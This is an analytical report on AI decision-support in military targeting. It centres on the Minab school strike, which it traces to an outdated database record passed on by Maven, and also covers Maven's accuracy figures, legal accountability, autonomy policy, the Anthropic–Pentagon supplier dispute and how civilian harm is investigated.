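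A ranking that uses outside information should do better. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal for software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This could cover every nomination with little staff time, and it wouldn't depend on the military's own database. It would miss places that the public map also gets wrong, and too many false anomalies would use up the time it was meant to save. Staff could check any ranking by fully reviewing a small random sample of the cases it rates as safe.

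### Maven's published accuracy figures

The accuracy figures available for Maven come from early tests. Just Security reports that the system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its score fell to 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times gives the same 60 and 84 percent figures for "objects" rather than tanks, and puts Maven's score below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an even older but higher figure, saying that Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after its combat trials began in the Middle East. The tests evidently covered different things, so the figures don't show that Maven got worse.

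It isn't clear what the 60 percent measures, so it can't be used reliably in the formulas. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of an acceptable answer, from two narrower measures. Recall is the share of real tanks that the system labels as tanks, and precision is the share of its "tank" labels that are right. In the invented town, recall is 90 percent, precision is 27 percent and overall accuracy is 95 percent, but a model that flagged nothing would be 98 percent accurate.

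If Maven's 60 percent is recall, the share of correct alerts still depends on the false-alarm rate, which the published accounts don't give. In the town, 20 percent of alerts from a model with 60 percent recall would be correct if it wrongly flagged 5 percent of civilian objects, and 92 percent would be correct if it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent. If the 60 percent is precision, it applies only where the mix of objects is similar to that in the test.

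The analysts' 84 percent accuracy also doesn't show how well they review the machine's output. Multiplying the machine's 40 percent error rate by the analysts' 16 percent would suggest that errors get past both in 6.4 percent of cases. But that assumes their errors are independent, and snow or camouflage could easily cause both to misidentify the same image. The 84 percent also measures how well analysts identify objects, and they may do worse after seeing the machine's label.

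A correct label can still lead to a wrong target. Pierson notes that knowing an object is a tank is often enough for analysis, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Defense One (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said "you need to have layers" of data to distinguish combatants from non-combatants. An accuracy score for tanks is therefore weak evidence of how often the software would mistake a bakery's warehouse for a rocket store.

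The models have also changed since these tests. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since 2024, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy", but neither gives a percentage, and nobody seems to have published a newer figure. MeriTalk reports that NGA has a scheme for accrediting models that includes accuracy criteria, so the agency presumably has better data.

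A new overall accuracy percentage for Maven would be of little use. Modern War Institute (2026) cautions that algorithms identify patterns reliably only in settings like those they trained in, and Larwood and colleagues recommend breaking accuracy down by type of object and operating environment. The useful figures for Maven would be recall and false-alarm rates for each kind of target in each kind of terrain and weather, and the share of the software's errors that analysts catch in the time they normally have.

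## How an outdated record led to the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base. According to press accounts of the US military's inquiry, the record American officers used for targeting still listed the building as military about ten years after a fence had separated it from the base. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by late October, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

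### The strike and the number of dead

Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reconstructs the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff telephoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. But a father told the newspaper that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting for his two sons when the first explosion came. A surviving teacher quoted by Airwars (2026) put the first explosion at about 11:16.

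Airwars counts at least two missiles that hit the school and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three, while the Associated Press could not establish the number. There is much less doubt about who fired them. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. A video the newspaper verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks.

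Airwars has compiled the best-documented death toll, identifying at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The Associated Press gives the group's full range as 157 to 168. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official Iranian toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the mission's figure as 157.

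Most of the higher death tolls come from the first weeks. In March, The New York Times reported at least 175 dead, citing Iranian officials, and Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165. A July CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, which would total 182. Elsewhere, state media gave 168 as the number of all the dead, so that total may have been misreported as the number of children.

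### From naval base to target list

The base belonged to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times used satellite images to date the fence between the base and the school to between 2013 and 2016. Over time, the watchtowers near the school came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

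The Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) record of the school was out of date. According to The New York Times, the agency's "target coding" still labelled the building as military when the coding reached US Central Command, which ran the war. One person told The Washington Post that the building had been identified as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area and wondered whether someone had confused the school with the depot. The agency had long paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. Its MIDB database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and The Decoder reports that the automated replacement is years behind schedule.

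In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected its entry. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the analyst's discovery was not widely enough known across military and intelligence staffs. The people developing targets therefore did not know the building was a school.

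The fullest account of what happened next is a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September 2026, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Torpey (2026) summarised it for Gizmodo in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Compiling the target list, which had once taken hours, took minutes.

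The databases also contained warnings that information on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's original story, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. The claim rests on a few anonymous sources who spoke to one outlet, but it is specific and fits the rest of the sequence.

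Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from the DIA's data, according to The New York Times. The Washington Post describes Maven as issuing precise coordinates for targets in this campaign. The two accounts could both be true if an officer used Maven to produce the coordinates, but neither newspaper says exactly how this was done for the school.

The missiles probably hit the building they were aimed at. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from a stray missile aimed at the base, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the US government rejected its findings. If the mission is right about the aim point, the staff located the building correctly but misidentified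 what it was used for, an error that more accurate weapons could not have corrected.

Old photographs seem to have been only part of the problem. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. But Bloomberg describes a 2018 satellite image that already shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If the staff had an image of similar quality from 2019, the school was visible in it. In that case, either nobody examined the image closely, or whoever did trusted the site's label over the visible signs of a school.

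### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made the same case from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They described the compound as a deliberate target, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades. People had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

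A similar error occurred in 1999, long before Maven. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people.

This is strong evidence that AI did not invent the target, but much weaker evidence on whether AI made people less likely to catch the mistake. According to Bloomberg's September account, officials involved in the inquiry thought some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it was unclear why. These users apparently trusted the absence of a warning, which is a different mistake from accepting a wrong label.

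Before this account appeared, Just Security had suggested that if Maven or a similar tool took in old DIA codes without checking them, it could pass them on "with a false aura of analytical confidence". That seems plausible, because "Recommended for day one" sounds like a conclusion that somebody has examined, even when it rests on a single old database entry. But nobody has published what Maven displayed for this target, so it isn't clear whether officers could see the age of the record next to the recommendation.

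Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that data quality is mainly the government's job. The company has a commercial interest in this position, but officials at the command that struck the school also have reason to share the blame with a supplier. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the checks users expected were technically possible and that users should have known whether they had them, though it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective.

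The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. In one, the target-development platform warned that information was old and commanders went ahead anyway. In the other, users assumed that Maven would warn them about old information. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and did not carry over to the other, or if the commanders who saw them were not the people using Maven. Better software might solve the problem if the warnings did not carry over between programs, but another warning might do very little if commanders saw the existing ones and went ahead anyway.

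Other critics focus on the pace that AI made possible. Bloomberg's sources said that striking more than 1,000 targets on the first day left less time for further confirmation. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials think the systems largely worked as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

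AI probably made the opening assault easier to organise, but the administration chose its size. The United States had also spent decades preparing for a possible war with Iran, so it didn't need to check every fixed site in a hurry. A slower campaign might not have spared the school. The naval buildings next door were a high priority and might have been near the top of even a much shorter target list, with the school still mislabelled.

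David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. He is very likely right, since American procedure requires it, but that fits every version of events described here. The inquiry's findings on Maven might settle more, but Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after November's midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The most defensible reading for now is that an old record made by humans caused the error, and that reliance on Maven and the pace of the campaign may help explain why nobody caught it.

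### Which check would have caught the error

Several of the standard checks would probably have passed the school as a valid target, because they depended on the same record.

| Check | Likely result for the school |
|---|---|
| Looking up the building's function | Passes, because the database listed it as military |
| Searching the no-strike list | Passes, unless somebody had added the school separately |
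| Estimating civilian harm | Probably passes, because specialists would expect few civilians in a military building |
| Legal review | Passes if the lawyer relies on the same record |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Catches the error if an agency examines a recent image or finds the 2019 note |
| Renewing evidence that is too old | Very probably catches the error |

The no-strike list might have worked if staff had kept it up to date from other sources. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date and had been updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the center's staff. No one can know whether those updates would have covered the school in Minab before February 2026.

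Vetting by outside agencies would have had a better chance of catching the outdated record, but only if one of the agencies had looked for new evidence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether the command asked for this optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this step for the first day of a new campaign.

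The simplest effective check was to look at a recent satellite image. The New York Times reports that when DIA data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The reported warnings suggest that the system detected old information, at least in general, but it failed as a safeguard because commanders could approve targets without resolving the warnings. Seven years is about 28 times the normal 90-day limit for images used in civilian harm estimates.

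Rechecking every target would have taken a lot of work but was probably feasible. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a recent image with a target's record, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 analysts. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the same 42 analysts could have checked all of those in advance in five and a half days. The half-hour is a guess, and doubtful cases would take longer. But the Israeli military said that the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and The New York Times reports that DIA and the geospatial agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at combatant commands.

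Commanders could also have postponed strikes on the targets with unresolved warnings. Delay can lose the surprise that benefits an opening attack and give ships time to leave port. But waiting a few days to strike a building with a ten-year-old description would usually lose much less military advantage than delaying an attack on a ship or a mobile launcher, because the building can't move.

Staff cuts made such checks harder. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's civilian harm teams had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had been cut from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. If each review took half an hour, ten people working ordinary hours could review 1,000 targets in a little over a week, while one person would need about three months. The remaining person could not have reviewed every target in time,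 though even the larger team might not have done so.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. The shortage of people to check targets therefore began before the staff cuts and the war.

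### Whether AI could have flagged the school

Computer vision could probably have detected that the site had changed. Military experts told Albergotti that human reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested this for Minab. Because the comparison depends on a reviewer becoming suspicious first, changes that reviewers miss may go undetected. Running it automatically on every fixed target would remove that dependence.

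The result of the comparison depends on which older image is used. Comparing an image from 2012 with one from 2026 would show the new walls and entrances and the missing watchtowers, but comparing 2019 with 2026 might show very little, because the building was already a school by 2019. The software would need to start from the last image in which somebody had confirmed the military use, and the database would need to record which image that was.

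A detected change would not prove that the building was civilian, because armed forces also put up walls at their bases. If half of 1,000 sites had changed visibly in ten years, the software would produce 500 alerts. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly a week for two people. That would be manageable before a war but difficult if the alerts first appeared the night before the attack.

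Public information might have been easier to use. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An automatic search for schools near each set of coordinates would have shown a school there, which is much more useful to a busy officer than a notice that some walls have moved. Planners couldn't rely on such searches alone, since many protected places have no online presence and an enemy could add false ones to a public map, but a map entry was enough reason to check the site again.

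A language model might also have found the analyst's 2019 remarks, given access to them. But the tool that held them was not linked to the target database, and linking the two would have helped human analysts too. Albergotti writes that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of error. That seems true of a system told to compare images or search public records, but much less true of one that ranks whatever the database contains. According to Bloomberg, Maven took in the outdated entry and returned it as a recommendation.

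A person familiar with Palantir's new features told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it's hard to say how well the features work without knowing how many false alarms they raised or sites they missed. Commanders could already bypass warnings, so the features would also have to do more than add new ones. An alert about a possible school would protect the people inside more reliably if commanders could not advance the target until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded what the building was.

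## Who is legally answerable for a targeting decision

The law already makes someone answerable for most mistaken strikes, but usually the state rather than an individual. Courts punish individuals mainly for what they intended, knew or carelessly failed to do, and an officer who accepts a machine's wrong finding generally believes it. AI therefore changes little about who is legally responsible, but it makes individual fault harder to prove. Requiring a named person to look at a recent image before each strike would make it easier to establish who was at fault when the target turned out to be a school.

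### The duty to verify a target

The central rule is article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must take constant care to spare civilians from planning through to the strike. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but Just Security describes article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

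American forces follow the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. A comparison in Lawfare shows that earlier versions said the law did not presume people or objects to be civilian. The 2023 revision reversed this. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series from the US Military Academy, commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute adds that officers may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

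An old database entry counts as information, so it can overcome the presumption that a building is civilian. If a warehouse is on file as a rocket store, the presumption no longer applies, even if a flour merchant has since moved in. The building is safer only if someone looks for newer evidence, as the duty to verify requires.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the law. On a strict reading, striking a civilian building is illegal whatever the attacker believed. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. Just Security argues that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful, and that failing to verify a target is a separate violation. On the American view, much therefore depends on whether the attacker could feasibly have checked the target better.

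### Whether a faster war makes less checking feasible

The law does not define "feasible" by a number of hours or analysts. So a commander who wants 1,000 strikes on the first day, or who has one person left to review strikes for civilian harm, might argue that only a quick check was feasible.

This has some support. Just Security accepts that the standard depends on the operational environment and the time and resources available. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced the 2023 revision, it stressed that the law lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance", even in high-intensity conflicts. Speed also has military value. No treaty sets a minimum number of analysts, and a court would struggle to decide how many a headquarters should have had.

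Others respond that the commander often chooses the pace and the size of the staff. Article 57 binds the people who plan an attack as well as those who approve it, so the duty arguably covers those choices too. Otherwise, an armed force could reduce its legal obligations by cutting the staff who carry them out.

The second answer seems stronger when the attacker chooses when to strike and the target can't move. Just Security argues that "everything feasible" is hard to reconcile with using years-old data on a fixed building that the United States could freely observe. The first answer seems stronger when the enemy's actions limit the time to decide, as when trucks are about to launch rockets. The officers on duty can then do only what time allows, and any complaint about staffing should go to whoever decided it.

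AI can also make more checking feasible. A commander whose software can search public maps for schools will find it hard to argue that there was no time to search them. So will a commander who used all the hours saved by AI to attack more targets.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

An honest mistake is rarely a war crime. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, covers attacks directed "intentionally" at civilian objects and generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined the court, and the US war crimes law covers murder and intentional serious injury but excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

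Just Security concluded that the Minab strike would fall well short of the Rome Statute's threshold if nobody involved knew the building was a school. The UN mission later found reasonable grounds for a war crime. The two assessments may rest on different evidence or legal standards. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor could try to show recklessness by pointing to warnings that commanders had ignored.

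A more realistic charge against an analyst is dereliction of duty, under article 92 of the American military's criminal code. The prosecutor must show that the analyst had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through negligence. The prosecutor need not prove that the analyst meant to hit a civilian building. But Just Security notes that the article covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian at the Defense Intelligence Agency who left the wrong code in a database.

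AI makes the duty and the negligence harder to prove. An analyst who confirms the label on a truck may have a duty to check the label, the whole image or its date, and a prosecutor has a weak case if the unit's rules don't specify which. The defence could also point out that the software recommended the target without showing the age of the record, or that the analyst's workload allowed only three minutes for each nomination. Even the West Point cadets accepted some of the machine's errors, so the analyst's lawyer could argue that a reasonably careful person might have done the same.

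**The approving commander.** Commanders answer for their own decisions under the same rules on intent and dereliction. The test under the law of war is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Dorsey warns that if software increasingly guides commanders' judgements, an algorithm may appear to justify an unlawful decision.

Suppose tests show that 1 percent of approved targets are wrong, and a commander who knows this approves 1,000. The commander can expect about ten wrong targets but doesn't know which they are, and may sincerely believe that each target is probably lawful. This probably doesn't amount to knowledge in the criminal sense. A prosecutor would have a better argument for recklessness, especially if an easy further check would have caught most of the errors.

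Command responsibility is a separate form of liability that covers crimes committed by subordinates. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security applies this more demanding test to military commanders as well, which overstates how hard it is to prosecute them under the treaty.

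Under either test, a subordinate must have committed a crime. An honest mistake by the analyst is usually not a crime, and software cannot commit one. The Army's rule that commanders are responsible for everything their staffs do is much broader. It can justify removing a commander from the job, but it does not establish criminal guilt.

**The legal adviser.** American doctrine places military lawyers at each level of the targeting process. They advise and the commander decides, so a lawyer would generally be complicit in a war crime only if they knowingly helped with an unlawful attack. A uniformed lawyer could also face a dereliction charge for failing to do a proper review. Relying on a file that turns out to be wrong is not enough by itself. Just Security regards a legal review based on outdated intelligence as a sign of systemic failure. If a language model drafted the legal section,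 investigators would also need to know whether the lawyer read the underlying reports or only the draft.

**Senior leaders.** A defense secretary who demands 1,000 strikes in a day may have contributed more to an error than the analyst who missed it, but would be harder to prosecute. According to Just Security, the secretary is a civilian and therefore outside the military code, and ordering a fast campaign is not in itself a crime. Reported warnings about old data in the Minab case could support an accusation of carelessness, but a leader who knew that many records were out of date did not necessarily know that one of them described a school. Leaders can also say that they relied on tested software and several layers of approval.

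The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in national security, makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The passage does not mention civilians near a target. Nobody can use the memorandum to enforce a right against the government in court.

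Developers could face criminal charges if they knowingly helped someone commit a crime, but that would be hard to prove for a general targeting tool. A civil claim for a defective product is more plausible, though American courts have made such claims very difficult when the harm occurs in combat. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a case that relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the United States and companies involved in building the Aegis system. The court held that, in combat, neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs authorised force.

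A 1988 Supreme Court decision gives suppliers another defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. That case concerned a helicopter. It is less clear how the test applies to a language model, because no specification can fix in advance what the model will write about every potential target.

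A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Someone claiming that the state failed to verify a target does not have to prove that any particular officer meant to harm civilians. The claimant must still show that further checks were feasible, and the state usually holds the evidence about what the software displayed and how much time the staff had.

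The usual remedy is compensation, but victims often can't force a state to pay it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and individuals can't bring cases there. Iran took the Flight 655 case to the court in 1989. The United States settled in 1996 and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

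### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

Some critics argue that AI creates a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

The argument assumes that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. In the warehouse example, the developer could not have predicted how the model would interpret those trucks. The analyst could not inspect the model's reasoning and had been told the model was reliable. The commander trusted an analyst who had followed procedure. If all three acted reasonably, it seems unfair to punish any of them for the night watchman's death.

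This argument is less convincing for decision support than for a weapon that selects its own target, because the analyst could have looked for other evidence. It is stronger if the analyst had only a few seconds or could not see the underlying reports. In either case, the analyst had the authority to reject the target but little ability to tell that it was wrong.

Defenders of existing law reply that command and state responsibility already fill the gap. State responsibility settles who owes compensation. Command responsibility fills much less of the gap because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Commanders also have a wider duty to answer for their staffs, but this helps only if superiors are willing to enforce it.

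Another reply is that people have always made deadly mistakes in war without committing crimes, as in the 1999 attack on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI could still make such mistakes more common by spreading a decision across more people and companies, each with a plausible reason to trust the others.

When people are meant to review the software's output, the accountability gap is mostly a problem of proof and enforcement. Armed forces could narrow it considerably by assigning specific checks in advance. If written orders require a named analyst to confirm the date of every image, failure to do so is much easier to prosecute as dereliction. Just Security argues that a human must remain accountable at the point of approval. That is reasonable, but blaming only the last person to approve a target would be unfair if senior leaders had made proper checking impossible.

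### Directive 3000.09 and its British and NATO counterparts

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains the directive's categories. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

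Software that only recommends targets largely falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system on its own. A targeting aid built into a missile launcher would be covered as part of the launcher, but the launcher would normally count as semi-autonomous if an operator chose each target. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but generally exempts semi-autonomous ones from these reviews.

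The boundary is less clear for a system like Maven, which also transmits the approved fire order. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to strikes should itself count as a weapon system. The war with Iran has strengthened the case for some form of regulation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, says the Pentagon used many decision support systems to plan strikes and that these need governance too.

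The law of war and ordinary targeting doctrine still apply to decision support, but the directive's special reviews and tests do not automatically apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive inadequate even for weapons, partly because of how it treats accountability. In June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed it.

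British and NATO policies apply to military AI more generally, so they cover decision support more directly. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the standards:

| | Document | What it asks of people | Software that only recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Largely outside |
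| Britain | Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" | Covered |
| NATO | Principles of Responsible Use (2021, revised 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | Covered |

Broader coverage does not necessarily mean closer checking. None of these phrases specifies how long an officer should spend on a target or which sources to consult. A few seconds might count as "appropriate" for an obvious tank but not for a warehouse with an old file. NATO's demand for clear human responsibility is probably the most useful wording for investigators, provided each headquarters records who is responsible for which check. These documents are policies, so breaching one is not in itself a crime.

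### What a supplier can restrict and what it can know

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much control a supplier can keep over the military's use of its AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military use of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

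In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept. It refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, excluding its products from military systems.

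A contract can prohibit a use, but the supplier may have no way to detect or prevent a breach. The district court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits on that use. Once the model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The version for government customers recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

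Anthropic therefore depended on what customers, contractors or journalists told it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that, according to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials cited such questioning as a reason to doubt the company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

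The government mainly objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. He also feared that the company might disable Claude or change how the model behaves during a war. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse to work with it, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

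Anthropic replied that it did not seek to make military decisions and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The evidence before the district court did little to support the fear of a sudden shutdown. The government's concern about future versions is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic decides how to train them and the military will want updates. The Pentagon can test each new model before using it, but no test will reveal every change in behaviour.

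The courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 the district court set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the definition does not require a bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

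Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it up (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

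Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped staff from using Claude to summarise a target folder or rank targets for a person to approve. Anthropic also would not have known if Claude had left a bakery's delivery contract out of its summary. A supplier's contract with the military could forbid target recommendations or require human review, but the supplier would need an independent auditor or access to records to know whether the military complied.

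NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That added control makes it harder for the government to blame a supplier for how officers use a model. But the supplier may know more than the military about the model's weaknesses, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for disclosing them. For example, if Anthropic or another company knew that its model often omitted evidence from long summaries and did not warn the Pentagon, it would share the blame for a resulting mistake, even if a court could not make it pay damages.

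## How mistaken strikes are investigated and what records survive

No one can fairly blame a supplier, an analyst or a commander for a mistaken strike until someone has found out what happened. In the American system, the command that carried out the strike usually investigates it. Its procedure is reasonably good for establishing whether civilians died, but it has no step for reconstructing what software showed an officer, and the data needed for that may be gone by the time the investigator arrives.

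### From a report of harm to an apology

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that covers all American forces. If the night watchman's brother writes to the US military about the bombed warehouse, his message goes to a civilian harm assessment cell, a team at the combatant command for that region. The cell also collects reports from aircrews, intelligence agencies, aid groups, journalists and social media. Each report needs a date, a time, a specific location and some sign that American forces may have been responsible. If the brother left out the time, the cell should try to ask him for it.

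An initial review then compares his report with the command's own strike records, allowing for some error in time and place. If no American operation fits, the reviewer can recommend closing the case. Otherwise the command carries out a civilian harm assessment to decide whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. This is a fairly low bar, because the reviewer doesn't need images, and a good reason to believe that civilians died is enough unless there is a better reason to believe they did not. The assessment should also estimate how many people were killed and injured, explain how it happened and list the sources. The command has to reopen the case if new information could change the result.

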